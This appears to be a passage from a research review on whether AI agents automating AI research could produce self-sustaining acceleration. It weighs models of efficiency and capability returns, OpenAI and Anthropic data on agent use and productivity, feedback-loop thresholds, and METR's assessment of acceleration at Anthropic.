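Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes another approach, asking which research tasks AI can do and how cheaply. The model, published in October, has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it does with a given amount of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both:

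efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = 3.45

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The 60% figure is uncertain because it depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and the main estimate of that rate uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

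Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37% only the return to efficiency fell short, in 7% only the return to capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. The 49% reflects the spread of published estimates and isn't a forecast. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because its return was lower than capability's in 80% of the draws.

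The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli averages four estimates of it, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed test score. Another estimate uses the small part of past gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, 0.09 a year. That estimate by itself would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, while Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency would put them at 2.7. Disagreement about how fast algorithms have improved therefore leads to disagreement about acceleration.

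This model includes compute for running AI researchers but none for experiments, which Tadepalli calls a critical omission. If experimental compute is two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill's correction would reduce the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.36. If Davidson is right that better algorithms reduce the compute that useful experiments need by the same factor, the correction disappears and the returns remain 1.07.

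## AI agents doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's research labour grew much faster than their compute because their own AI agents took over part of the work. This is the closest there has been to a real-world test of whether abundant labour speeds up AI progress when chips are scarce. The test is imperfect because both labs were also adding chips and changing their methods, and each chose which figures to publish.

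### More agent hours than human hours

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The October figures in the table come from a November sequel of the same title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarise the sequel.

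| Agent use per researcher, per day | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Value at list prices, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Value at list prices, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The median value rose about fourfold in two months, and Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. List prices are what outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are lower. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher's pay at $350,000 a year, which is about $1,400 per working day.

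Hours and prices measure only activity. Spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models, and an agent that runs all night adds to the total even if its work is useless. Success rates are a better measure of what agents accomplish. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

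People still set most of the research direction. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the coding agent Codex had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind of judgement, in which a separate copy of Claude compared models' suggested next steps with what researchers had done. At 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, proposed a better step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

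### Agents need chips as well

Each agent runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, agents took a tenth of the compute that would otherwise have gone to experiments and training. The share could then rise at most another tenfold, after which more agent labour would require new chips or more efficient inference.

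At $2 a chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day, which gives a rough idea of the hardware behind the spending figures. OpenAI uses fewer than that per researcher, because its list prices include profit, but even half as many would be three times the hardware of the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Whether experiments wait for chips or for ideas

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe several shortages at once. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the record could reflect more chips, more agent labour or both.

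Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It identifies human code review as a new bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It also says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. Ideas are evidently plentiful at Anthropic, although good judgement about which ones to pursue may be scarce.

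On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure systems after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but work on other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers therefore had other experiments ready to run. Those experiments may have been much less valuable, since researchers with few good ideas would also find some use for spare chips.

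OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If both losses would hurt equally, compute matters somewhat more than staff. Suppose that research output is headcount^x × compute^(1 − x). Then:

0.6^x = 0.7^(1 − x), so x = 0.41

Compute gets the other 59% of the weight, not far from the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated from lab spending. But the question was hypothetical, and few people have made that trade.

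### The fourfold productivity gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases in their answers.

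Outside evidence also gives reasons for doubt. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools made programmers less productive, and a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

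OpenAI's survey suggests an even smaller effect on research as a whole. Losing 30% of its compute should reduce a team's output by at most about 30%. Researchers who would accept that loss to keep their agents therefore value them at no more than a 1.4-fold gain in output (1 ÷ 0.7). The gain on individual tasks could still be much larger if other parts of the research process, such as waiting for experiments, have not sped up.

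The strongest evidence for a large productivity gain is the amount of code engineers produce. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies at least a twofold gain for researchers under standard economic models, provided each line is as useful as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and extra code is a poor measure of research when agents make code very easy to write.

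### When the feedback would sustain itself

A productivity gain from AI can speed up the work on the next model, which can raise productivity again. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would be strong enough to accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour. It must satisfy:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

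Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year:

return to research = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The threshold for the middle term is then:

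1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

This is the threshold because each improvement in algorithms is just enough to produce another of the same size. A 1% improvement raises the index by 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 1%, which over time produces another 1% improvement.

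Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of the gain from AI were not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the rise per point was:

4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%

The survey covered Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the match with 16 points is only approximate. If each point raised productivity by 15%, compounding, 16 points would have raised it more than ninefold.

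With a 9% response, the product of the three terms is 0.56. An initial improvement still leads to a second one 56% as large, then a third 32% as large as the first, and so on, until the total is 2.3 times the first. But the effect dies out unless people, chips or money keep adding new improvements from outside the loop.

### What would change the result

The next table shows how the 0.56 changes under different assumptions about what the fourfold gain applies to and how fast efficiency grows.

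| Change to the calculation | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a third of the weight in research | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the estimate for small models | 0.21 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess | 1.18 |

A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency would put the loop above the threshold. But this rate is hard to reconcile with a rise of 6.5 points on the index per 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which would require effective compute to grow only 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, software would have contributed less than twofold.

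The response to better models may also be rising. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the recent figure is probably higher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot for a randomised trial that could measure it. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. That gain would reach 15% a point only if the two models were no more than about four points apart on the index. It also comes from one well-defined coding task, and agents are usually better at such tasks than at deciding what to study.

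Compute shortages would push the other way. If extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments, each better model adds less to research as agents multiply. Cunningham and colleagues also show that, when a lab spends its money efficiently, the response to capability is:

response = γ × inference's share of R&D spending

γ measures how much one better agent is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates based on 2023 research put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach a response of 0.15, a lab would have to spend between half and all of its R&D budget on inference. The estimates are old, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share it spends on inference, but these figures are a reason to expect a large rise in inference spending before the loop could sustain itself.

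More efficient inference might get around that limit. If agents find ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can run more agents. This second loop could take the total above 1 even if the main loop alone falls short. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the second loop is strong today, because returns on extra spending on agents diminished quickly in the NanoGPT speedrun.

### The loop that runs through revenue

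The calculation so far holds compute fixed, but better models earn more money, which buys more chips. In an April 2026 working paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out how such loops combine. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, so several weak loops can have a combined strength above 1.

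A rough calculation shows how much revenue might matter. Frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* With the index rising 14 points a year, that is about 11% per point. If revenue buys training compute in proportion, and each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, the strength of this loop is:

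0.11 × 6.5 = 0.72

Adding the 0.56 from software gives 1.28, which is above the threshold. The calculation is generous because it attributes all revenue growth to better models and none to customers discovering what existing ones can do. It also assumes that labs can turn money into compute without delay or rising prices, but compute rents rose in early 2026 and a new data centre takes a year or two. Even if the total is above 1, the acceleration would depend on a growing supply of chips, so a shortage of memory or electricity could stop it, but not a purely software loop.

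### How much of the faster trend is due to agents

Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November. The trend seems to be real, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task.

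Growth in compute probably explains about half of this pace. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, time horizons are proportional to R&D compute raised to the power of 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, horizons should grow 3.4-fold (4^0.885), which is 53% of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale. Agents could have contributed at most the other 47%, which also includes the effects of new training methods and better data.

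Anthropic's own examples suggest that agents contributed much less than that, at least at first. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, a 22-fold increase. A year after that, Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours, an eightfold increase. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so the fast growth began before agents did much research. The arrival of reasoning models is a more likely cause.

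The trend also comes mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to checkable work, such as optimising code, more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

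The best case that agents have recently contributed to progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

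Training compute is only part of what a lab uses, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rose by the same factor, labour would get 55% of the credit, and multiplying that share by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half, which supports the idea that its hardware grew unusually fast. But that spending includes serving customers, and part of the increase was due to higher rents.

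Tom Davidson interprets the same evidence differently in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He assumes that labour growth accelerated while compute growth did not, and concludes that a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that compute shortages make extra labour almost worthless. But compute could still limit research to not much more than its current speed. In the substitution formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 caps research at twice its original speed, and an elasticity of 0.67 caps it at four times, or only about twice today's speed. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later.

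Records of how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments before and after October 2025 would do much to settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and Davidson. METR saw internal data on compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
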